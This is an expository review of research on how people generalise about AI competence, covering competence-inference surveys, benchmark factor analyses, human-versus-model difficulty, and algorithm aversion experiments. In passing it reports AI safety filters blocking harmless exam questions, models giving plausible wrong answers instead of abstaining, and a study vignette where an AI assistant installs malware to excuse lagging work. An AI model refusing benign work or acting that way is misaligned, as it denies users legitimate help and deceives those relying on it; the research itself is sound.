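A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and more, can still do worse in use, even though it can never score lower on a fixed test. This can happen because users decide which tasks to give a model by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues give an example from mathematics. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus, conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it all three subjects, so it gets the single-variable calculus wrong.

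If each subject has 100 questions, the first model gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. The second model has a lower success rate but gives 100 more correct answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 to users and a wrong one subtracts α, the first model is worth 100 and the second 200 − 100α, so the second model's users are worse off only when a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

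Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models, provided the better model gets at least one question wrong and the worse model gets at least one right. They consider users who give the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. The proof does not establish how often real users choose so badly.

### Nineteen thousand judgments

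Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific to find out how people do choose. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, one made up mostly of exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry and the other of reasoning puzzles.

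Most pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, tells people little about whether it can add. To avoid gathering thousands of responses that showed no change, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used it to pick more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments.

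Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. So people's guesses follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about. A mistake in chemistry, for instance, lowers their confidence about metabolism.

Wrong answers also change people's beliefs more often than right ones. For randomly chosen pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of 0.46 that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer, and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for everyday questions, because BERT learned from a sample with a high proportion of pairs that change beliefs, but the survey data show a similar difference. In one example, which also fits the ability model, a correct answer to an easy question about colours barely affects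 expectations about a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer lowers them.

### Did GPT-4 mislead its users more?

The best-known result of the study is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly. It rests on a score that compares people's beliefs with a model's actual answers. For a question where the model is right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0) and the person's belief is b, the score is

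y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b)

Confidence in a right answer earns credit, and doubt about a wrong answer earns α times as much. Someone facing these stakes should use the model when b is at least α(1 − b), which means when

b ≥ α / (1 + α)

The deployment threshold is how sure a person should be of the model's answer before using it. It is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Vafa and colleagues averaged the score over 500 pairs of questions for each of eight models, then divided by the highest possible average so that a perfect judge of the model would score 1.

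| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best at the 50% threshold and Alpaca scores worst, but at 99% their positions are reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

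The evidence for this is thin. At 99%, the best and worst scores are only 0.013 apart and have no error bars. The beliefs are also simulated. BERT estimated what people would think after each answer, using average beliefs from the survey, so no participant in this part of the study judged GPT-4 or Alpaca.

The bigger problem is that, at high thresholds, the score barely depends on how many questions the model got wrong. When α is large, right answers hardly count, and dividing by the highest possible total cancels out the number of wrong ones. The score is then close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong, which measures how much people doubted the model on those questions.

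Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and another gets 200 wrong. On the questions each model gets wrong, people are 61% confident that the first model is right and 63% confident that the second is. At a very high threshold, the first model scores 0.39 and the second 0.37, so the first looks safer. But if people use each answer with a probability equal to their confidence, they will accept 366 wrong answers from the first model and 126 from the second, which makes the second the better choice for anyone with a lot to lose from errors.

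These confidence levels are close to those in the study. If GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions correctly, its two scores imply that simulated users were on average about 62% confident on the questions it got right and 63% confident on those it got wrong. Any accuracy between 70% and 85% gives similar figures. The simulated users could barely tell GPT-4's correct answers from its wrong ones, and its lead at the 50% threshold comes almost entirely from being right more often. Someone who was 62% confident about every question would have given it a score of 0.57.

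The score also doesn't apply the threshold to anyone's decision. A person who is 63% sure of an answer should not use it when the threshold is 99%, yet the formula treats that person as mostly relying on it.

The idea of false confidence still has some merit. A model that is right more often makes a good first impression more often, which raises people's confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones. In these data the effect seems to be about two percentage points, much too small to outweigh GPT-4's greater accuracy.

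A smaller experiment in the same paper, which used real beliefs, supports the general argument better. Participants saw answers to school chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them. They then estimated how the same respondent would do on another question. Whether participants were confident of a right answer or of a wrong one, they were correct more often about people than about language models. The human answers came from only 15 people and the questions from only two tasks, but the result is what one would expect if people's habits of generalising developed around other people.

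Nobody seems to have repeated the main measurement with newer models. Humanity's First Exam, the test of simple questions, allows a related check because it contains near-copies of each question. If a failure reflected a missing skill, a model that failed one version should tend to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues found very little of this tendency. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures had been independent, it would have answered every question correctly in 77.4% of the groups of four, and it actually did so in 80.5%. Across the twelve best models, the actual figure was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than independent failures would predict. Choosing questions that models had failed may have scattered the failures somewhat. Still, people in the 2024 survey revised their beliefs most readily when questions were related, while a single error by a current model can be weak evidence even about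 a nearly identical question.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which might seem to justify generalising quite freely. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) treated 591 language models as test-takers and 12 benchmarks as the tests, and found that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. For comparison, they report that people's results on different ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that a single common factor, which psychologists call g (for general intelligence), accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

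Other analyses agree that scores rise and fall together but differ on how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2023 study of 29 models that found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

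Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on nearly any test, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect by subtracting the average improvement over time. Across 19 models scored on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation before the subtraction and 77% after it, so a model that did well for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

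Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The first group has eight models and the second only four, which is too few to establish a trend.

The reason benchmark scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves a model's performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference would show on a task that no developer had worked on, where only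 the deep explanation gives a reason to expect success.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. The largest pattern in the scores after the general factor distinguished models that were good at using a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. Most of these were versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the pattern "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI notes that the pattern is only borderline significant.

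### Comparing models and comparing tasks

Even a perfect general factor would not justify inferring that a model can do an easy task because it can do a hard one. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on difficult mathematics, and 20%, 35% and 50% on counting objects in pictures. The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, so anyone who knows the mathematics scores can tell which model counts best. But that model still miscounts half the time, so it would be wrong to conclude from its 90% in mathematics that it can count reliably.

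The general factor describes differences between models, but people usually infer one model's competence at a task from its performance on other tasks. A general factor supports this kind of inference about humans because almost everyone finds the same things easy. Language models, however, can all share the same unusual strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall ability.

This also answers an objection from the ADeLe Team, who developed a different method of testing models. They argue that it is inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. The two claims are compatible if jaggedness is measured by comparing models with people, as in the jaggedness index, and the factors are measured by comparing models with each other. The team explains more convincingly why factor analysis misses some abilities.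 It depends on differences between models, so an ability that every model has, or a weakness that a whole generation of models shares, can't show up as a factor.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, placed AI models and groups of people on a common scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can put the tasks in the right order of difficulty for both. To fit one anyway, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. Those benchmarks matter most for inferring performance on easy tasks from performance on hard ones.

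When they put those benchmarks back and allowed four separate abilities, their statistical model predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. The four abilities were roughly abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. They estimated that in late August 2026 the best models exceeded every group of people on scientific knowledge, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles. The estimates rest on sparse data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Four of the ten runs of the analysis also placed the human groups differently.

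### Where human difficulty is a guide

Inferring that a system can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones is justified to the extent that what is hard for people is also hard for the system. Researchers call this match difficulty concordance. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues drew attention to its absence. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, summarising the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, said that larger and more heavily trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones. They also tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question.

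The first of these trends does not seem to have lasted. On Humanity's First Exam, a company's larger models are generally more reliable on simple questions than its smaller ones, with some exceptions. For example, Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon had a perfect record on 86% of the groups, compared with 81% for the company's flagship. The second trend has held up better. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong responses.

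The most direct test of the step from hard to easy used pairs of questions in which the hard one contains the easy one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, took an easy question, such as how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and added a step, such as two windows in each bedroom. Anyone who can count the windows can count the bedrooms. They then calculated how likely a model is to solve an easy question given that it has solved the hard version. With P(a) for a model's chance of solving an easy question and P(b) for its chance on the matching hard one, this is

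Σ P(a)·P(b) / Σ P(b)

summed over all the pairs. A person would score 100%, apart from careless slips.

| GPT-4 Turbo, early 2024 | Hard questions solved | Easy questions solved | Easy solved, given hard solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Programming | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |

The easy questions were easier for every model tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, so human difficulty was a fair guide to average performance. It was much less useful for spotting exceptions. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's chance of failing the easy version of a question was 3.8% overall and 3.2% when it had solved the hard version. In following instructions, the chance of failure was about half as high when it had solved the hard version. Users could therefore infer something from a success on the hard version, but far less than they could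 have inferred about a person. These models are long out of date, and the stronger ones in the study were generally more consistent.

Across wider ranges of tasks, concordance depends heavily on the subject. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) tested models that can read both text and images. Their accuracy on verbal reasoning fell as the questions got harder for people, but their accuracy on visual reasoning was about the same at every level of difficulty, much as ChatGPT's was on school mathematics and science. *CogToM* (2026), a set of tests of whether models understand what other people know and believe, compared models' accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on an answer. The two matched on most kinds of task, but on tasks about what a character can perceive, the experts always agreed and the models were right less than 30% of the time.

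On some tasks, people and models even fail in the same ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about everyday causes and effects. People were right only 71% of the time. Seemingly arbitrary changes of wording affected both groups, and their errors followed similar patterns. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the people's errors, since a second group of people made the same mistakes when they saw a question twice, and defended them. On these questions, someone who expected a model to fail where people fail would often have been right.

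The kinds of mistakes models make may also be becoming more human. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), researchers compared wrong solutions to 56 of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and trained programs to tell human errors from machine errors. The programs were more accurate when the machine errors came from weaker models. However, this finding only concerns what the errors look like, and a model could make human-looking errors on puzzles that no person would get wrong.

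On Humanity's First Exam, how hard people found a question didn't help predict whether models would solve it, even among questions that people find simple. The eighteen models solved 89% of the original questions that all four human raters had got right, and 93% of those that one rater had missed. Because the exam concentrates on models' known weak spots, this result can't show how well human difficulty predicts model performance in general.

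Asking a model which tasks it finds hard is not a reliable way to predict where it will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam and separately rated the difficulty of each question. They could pick out the very hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings had little to do with how often they succeeded. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on questions the model had rated easy.

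### Failures that are not failures of ability

A wrong answer is poor evidence of what a system can't do when something other than a lack of ability caused the error. The form of the input is a common cause. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks that economists use in experiments to make participants work for their pay. The models got addition right 100% of the time but were weak at counting zeros, which requires a visual search, even though economists have traditionally considered addition more demanding. If a model miscounts a page of zeros, the better inference is that it will have trouble with other tasks that depend on looking closely, not that it is bad with numbers.

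Reasoning effort is another cause. Many current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer, and users don't always know which setting they are using. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had a perfect record on 8% of the question groups in Humanity's First Exam. At high effort, that rose to 45%, and a small amount of reasoning produced most of the gain. A failure at the lowest setting is therefore weak evidence that the same model would fail at a higher setting, except on vision, where extra reasoning helps much less.

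Some failures involve no attempt at the question. Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses on the exam, although the questions were harmless. The blocked responses were concentrated in a few groups of questions and lowered its share of perfect records from 67% to 63%. Small models also made mistakes in simple procedures on text. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 such mistakes, and in 42 of them the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

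Each of these causes supports a different prediction. If the model misread a picture, it may have trouble with other pictures, but that is no reason to expect trouble with the same puzzle in words. A mistake made at a low effort setting may disappear at a higher one, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model can count. A user can often tell the causes apart by asking again, rewording the question, typing out what the picture shows or raising the effort. If the error persists after all of these, the most likely explanation is that the model lacks the ability.

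Someone who only needs the result has less reason to care whether the model misread the picture or cannot count. The count is wrong either way, and a company whose product runs the model on pictures at low effort will get the failures that come with that setup. The cause matters when people use the failure to predict something else, such as whether the same system could find a flaw in a piece of software.

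### Predicting from what a task demands

People could generalise more safely if they knew which abilities each task requires and how much of each ability a system has. This is the idea behind ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, subject knowledge or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with descriptions of the levels. A language model uses these descriptions to rate every question on every scale.

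A system's results on thousands of rated questions show what level it can handle on each scale. In a simplified example with four abilities, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Its high level on the third ability doesn't make up for this, which people miss when they treat ability as a single quantity.

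Some scales measure features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Ten simple additions are harder to get completely right than one, but only because there are more chances to slip. An unusual question is harder than a famous one because the system can't have memorised the answer. Measuring these features helps to distinguish failures caused by a lack of ability from those caused by a test's length or unfamiliarity.

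The researchers tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, a program that used the ratings to forecast results gave the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time when the questions were new but the tasks familiar, and 85% of the time when the tasks were also new. The lowest figures for any of the 15 models were 78% and 73%. On new tasks and new benchmarks, the forecasts were better than those of programs that learned directly from the text of the questions. An average score can't distinguish between questions in this way, because it gives a model that scores 80% on a mathematics competition an 80% chance on every question, even if one is very easy and another very hard.

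The method has so far covered only text, so it doesn't address errors of visual perception. The most advanced model in the test was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The method is also impractical for ordinary users, few of whom will rate their requests on 18 scales before deciding whether to trust the reply.

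## Algorithm aversion: losing confidence after seeing errors

After seeing a system make a mistake, people often go back to doing the job themselves or ask another person, which makes sense if the person does the job better. Few forecast the system's results before deciding whether to rely on it. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In this research, "algorithm" covers everything from a chatbot to a simple statistical formula.

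Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that some researchers also use the term when nobody knows whether the algorithm or the person is better, or even when the person is better. In that last case, preferring the person looks correct, and "warranted distrust" is a better name for it. When an AI system's abilities are uneven, refusing to use it can be a mistake on one task and sensible on another.

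Moral objections to machine decisions are a separate matter, because evidence of accuracy doesn't answer them. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and that they object to this approach to moral choices. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes one scenario in which a health insurer considers letting an algorithm make certain decisions about customers' plans. A customer could object to this even if they accepted that the algorithm predicts costs perfectly.

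In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people became more reluctant to use an algorithm after gaining experience with it. Unfamiliarity can also keep people from using an algorithm, but that reluctance should be present before they see it perform and fade as they get used to it.

### Betting on a model or on a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts, such as test scores and work experience, about each of a series of real applicants and predicted how the applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

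The experiment had four groups of participants. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the outcome of each. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the outcomes. A third made their own predictions and saw the model's as well, along with the outcomes, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus in ten new cases. The bonus paid a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

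People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97% larger in two other studies, where the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw during practice, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw the model and a human side by side, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Those 610 still chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance.

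Seeing a human's errors didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human, even though those errors were larger than the model's. The pattern also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant's predictions, so pride can't fully explain it. People also weren't choosing the human in the hope of a perfect prediction, because participants in every group that answered the question thought the model was more likely than the human to get an answer exactly right.

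### Was losing confidence a mistake?

The largest study, with 1,036 participants, shows more precisely where people went wrong. The table gives their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 and their estimates of how many of the 50 states the model and they themselves would rank exactly right.

| Results seen in practice | Confidence in model | Confidence in self | States right, model | States right, self |
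|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 2.92 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Own only | 3.61 | 2.78 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| Model's only | 3.34 | 2.83 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.90 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual performance | | | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People without practice expected far too much of the model by this measure. Those who saw its results had good reason to lower their expectations, but didn't lower them enough. They were too pessimistic, however, about the model's average error. Those who had seen both sets of results estimated it at 6.5 places, when it was about 4.4. People without practice had guessed 5.1.

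Seeing the model's results halved the number of states people expected it to get right, and seeing their own results also halved the number they expected to get right themselves. But their confidence in the model fell by 0.41 points, while their confidence in themselves fell by only 0.14, a drop that could be chance.

Even after seeing both, participants on average rated the model above themselves on all of these measures, but many still didn't choose it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before they would choose it.

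One possible justification is that people, unlike a fixed formula, learn. Participants did think humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true here, a person's past errors would be a weaker guide to future ones. But people in the airline study were off by an average of 8.3 places both in practice and in the rounds that counted.

People who supervise machines also give failures more weight than successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an automated aid for identifying faults and found that its failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because when an aid is nearly always right, a failure tells people more about it than another success does.

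The models in the forecasting experiments did one narrow task, and their forecasts were off by varying amounts, as any forecaster's would be. The results did not depend on a strange mistake, so people can reject an algorithm without any sign that its abilities are uneven.

### A small amount of control

In later experiments, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people change the model's output. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They learned in advance that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Given a choice between the model's predictions and their own, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

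The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 47% of those who couldn't adjust the model's predictions chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those with a limit of 5, and 68% of those with a limit of 2. Those with a limit of 2 moved the predictions by an average of only 1.3 percentiles.

An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so people's reluctance to use the fixed model can't have come only from a belief that it was inaccurate. They also seem to have wanted some control over the result, which fits the desire for agency that Sunstein and Gaffe list among the causes of algorithm aversion.

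In these two experiments, people who could adjust the model predicted better, mainly because more of them used it. In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants more freedom, letting them change 10 of the model's 20 predictions by any amount. Of these participants, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change it, but their predictions were no better, partly because they changed the model's predictions too much.

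These models were better than people across the whole task, so small adjustments did little harm. With an uneven system, a user may need to reject an answer completely where the system is weak and leave it unchanged where the system is strong. Letting people make small adjustments could make them willing to use such a system without protecting them from its worst errors.

### Errors that people find easy to avoid

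If people judge machines by what humans find difficult, a failure on an easy task should reduce their trust more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux found a small effect of this kind in mathematics and a larger one for strange answers from a parenting chatbot. Older research on automation also supports this prediction.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People whose aid had failed on easy trials also trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often there, which hurt their overall performance. This is a simple case of competence inference, because they took failures on one kind of trial as evidence about another.

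*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to confirm the result. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, each labelled as describing one or the other. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". The researchers had ranked the sentences by how many people in an earlier group classified them correctly, but didn't show participants this ranking.

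Three groups of 45 people saw the same sentences and eight wrong labels, so the labels were 73% accurate in each group. The groups differed only in where the errors appeared.

| Where the errors were | Labels participants agreed with | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

Participants estimated the lowest accuracy when the errors were on easy sentences. Judging by the middle column, this may simply be because they noticed more of those errors. They rejected nearly all of the wrong labels on easy sentences but accepted most of the wrong labels on impossible ones. Some explained that they went along with the label when in doubt.

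Agreement differed by 22 points between the top and bottom rows, but estimated accuracy differed by only 12. If people also punished easy errors more severely, their estimates should have fallen further than their agreement did. When participants rated the performance from "very poor" to "excellent", their ratings didn't differ significantly between errors on easy sentences and errors on difficult ones. Participants also didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels. The experiment therefore shows that obvious errors are easier to notice, but gives little reason to think that people judge machines more harshly for them.

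### When easy errors made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) told participants whether each attempt had succeeded, so participants did not have to notice errors themselves. The researchers also preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on eight new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People therefore do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who thinks the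 tool will succeed half the time, and who doesn't mind the risk or effort, should bid $0.25.

More errors lowered the average bid only mildly, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Taken at face value, the bids imply that participants expected a 54% success rate after seeing the tool succeed 90% of the time, and a 42% rate after seeing it succeed 50% of the time. But they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so some of their doubts may have been about their own instructions.

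The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.16). But the experiment was only large enough to detect a difference of about five cents. Two extra errors lowered bids by just two or three cents, so the experiment could have missed a penalty for easy errors of that size.

Two other results suggest that easy errors had some effect. Participants' general expectations of AI, such as whether it makes them more productive, fell more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replicating, but it fits the idea that newcomers to AI project human difficulty onto it the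 most.

### Expected patterns and clear patterns

Anthis and colleagues explain why easy errors mattered so little by distinguishing between alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of successes matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. A pattern that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples, but one that doesn't can still become clear with more experience or if it is easy to spot.

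In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to spot. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, or in reverse, so the failures were grouped at one end of the sequence. A tool's failures on simple diagrams were surprising, but people could quickly learn what it did badly. The parents who saw the chatbot confuse car seats with baby food had no such pattern to learn. They knew it could make bizarre mistakes but couldn't predict where the next one would occur.

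This would reconcile the two experiments, but nobody has yet tested it by varying both factors. Anthis and colleagues propose such a test. For instance, errors could depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels, which users would struggle to notice. They expect an unclear pattern of errors to reduce use more than an unexpected one.

Participants may also have learned where the tool fails without this showing in their average bids. The new diagrams included two easy ones, two hard ones and four in between. Participants who had learned the pattern perfectly would bid less on easy diagrams after seeing easy errors, and less on hard ones after seeing hard errors, so the two averages could be the same. The averages could also match if participants ignored difficulty. Comparing bids on each kind of diagram would help to distinguish people who had learned where the tool fails from people who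 had only counted its failures.

The tasks may also have been too similar to provoke much surprise. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, and a person could draw any of them. A tool that fails to connect three boxes looks clumsy, but it lacks the contrast of a system that proves a famous theorem yet miscounts mugs.

### When one system's failure counts against another

People may also hold an error against systems other than the one that made it. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (*Algorithmic Transference*, 2023) found that people generalise failures more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

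One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A similar study found a gap of about the same size among people who worked or had trained in technology.

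This comparison alone can't show whether participants were generalising from a failure or generally believed that algorithms make more mistakes, because they all read about a failure before giving a rating. In a further study, participants rated algorithms as much more alike than people doing the same work (5.60 against 4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failures. In another, the extra generalisation disappeared when participants read that the algorithms had little in common. If it had come from a general dislike of algorithms, it should have remained.

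Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one assistant's wrongdoing similarly affects judgments of other assistants. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that either behaved normally or installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. They then rated how likely that type of assistant, human or AI, was to act immorally in general. In the first study, with 720 people, reading about the misdeed raised the rated likelihood of immoral behavior for both human and chatbot assistants, with no significant difference between the two.

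The difference appeared in a second study, in which 684 people rated "humans, in general" and "AIs, in general". One AI's misdeed raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, while one human's misdeed left the rating for humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and say that people judged AIs more harshly. Ratings of AIs did change more, but even after the misdeed, participants considered AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. Participants also had a lifetime of evidence about humans and much less about AI. A single example should change an opinion more when that opinion is based on little evidence, so the larger change for AIs needn't reflect unfairness.

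### When it is reasonable to generalise

Whether one system's failure is evidence about another depends on what they share. Suppose a certain flaw occurs in a fraction q of systems, and system A turns out to have it. Let s be the probability that system B shares the component responsible. If it does, B has the flaw too, and if it doesn't, B has it at the ordinary rate. The probability that B has the flaw is then

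s + (1 − s) · q

If q = 0.10 and two products almost certainly run on the same model, s might be 0.9, and finding a flaw in one raises the probability of the same flaw in the other to 0.91. For two systems with little in common, s might be 0.1, and the probability rises only to 0.19.

The benefit systems in the transference studies probably don't resemble one another. Longoni and colleagues note that American government agencies either hire various outside companies or build their systems themselves. Chatbots have more in common. Many misread pictures, for instance, so someone who sees one chatbot miscount the objects in a picture has good reason to check another chatbot's count.

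That inference is safest for the same task and for models released at about the same time. The miscount is weak evidence of how well the other chatbot writes code, and almost no evidence about a formula that calculates unemployment benefits. The evidence also goes out of date, because a newer version may no longer have the weakness.

Copies of a faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every case they handle, whereas two clerks in one office may make different mistakes. Longoni and colleagues mention an automated system in Michigan that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. A resident who learned that the system had falsely accused a neighbour had more reason to worry than if one clerk had made the accusation and another were handling the resident's own case.

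### Not using AI and not fearing it

Experiments on algorithm aversion measure whether people will use a system, how much they will pay for it and how well they expect it to work, but not whether they think AI is harmless. Someone who sees a chatbot make a foolish mistake may give up on it and decide that AI is too weak to be dangerous, or may worry that companies are putting unreliable systems in charge of important decisions.

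The story of Tammy Dobbs supports the second reaction. Participants who expected Kentucky's algorithm to fail had just read how such a failure could take away nearly half of a disabled woman's care, so their low opinion of its ability was a reason to expect more harm from it. The malicious-software experiments come closer to measuring beliefs about risk, because participants rated how likely AIs were to behave badly, but those ratings don't cover how much damage a more capable system could do. A lower bid for a diagram tool doesn't measure that either, since the bidder might think AI is hype or might want governments to restrict it.

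## Algorithm appreciation and overtrust

People often expect too much of an algorithm before they see it make mistakes, as participants did in the airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues. Researchers use several terms for favouring machines or relying on them too heavily, and the terms mean different things.

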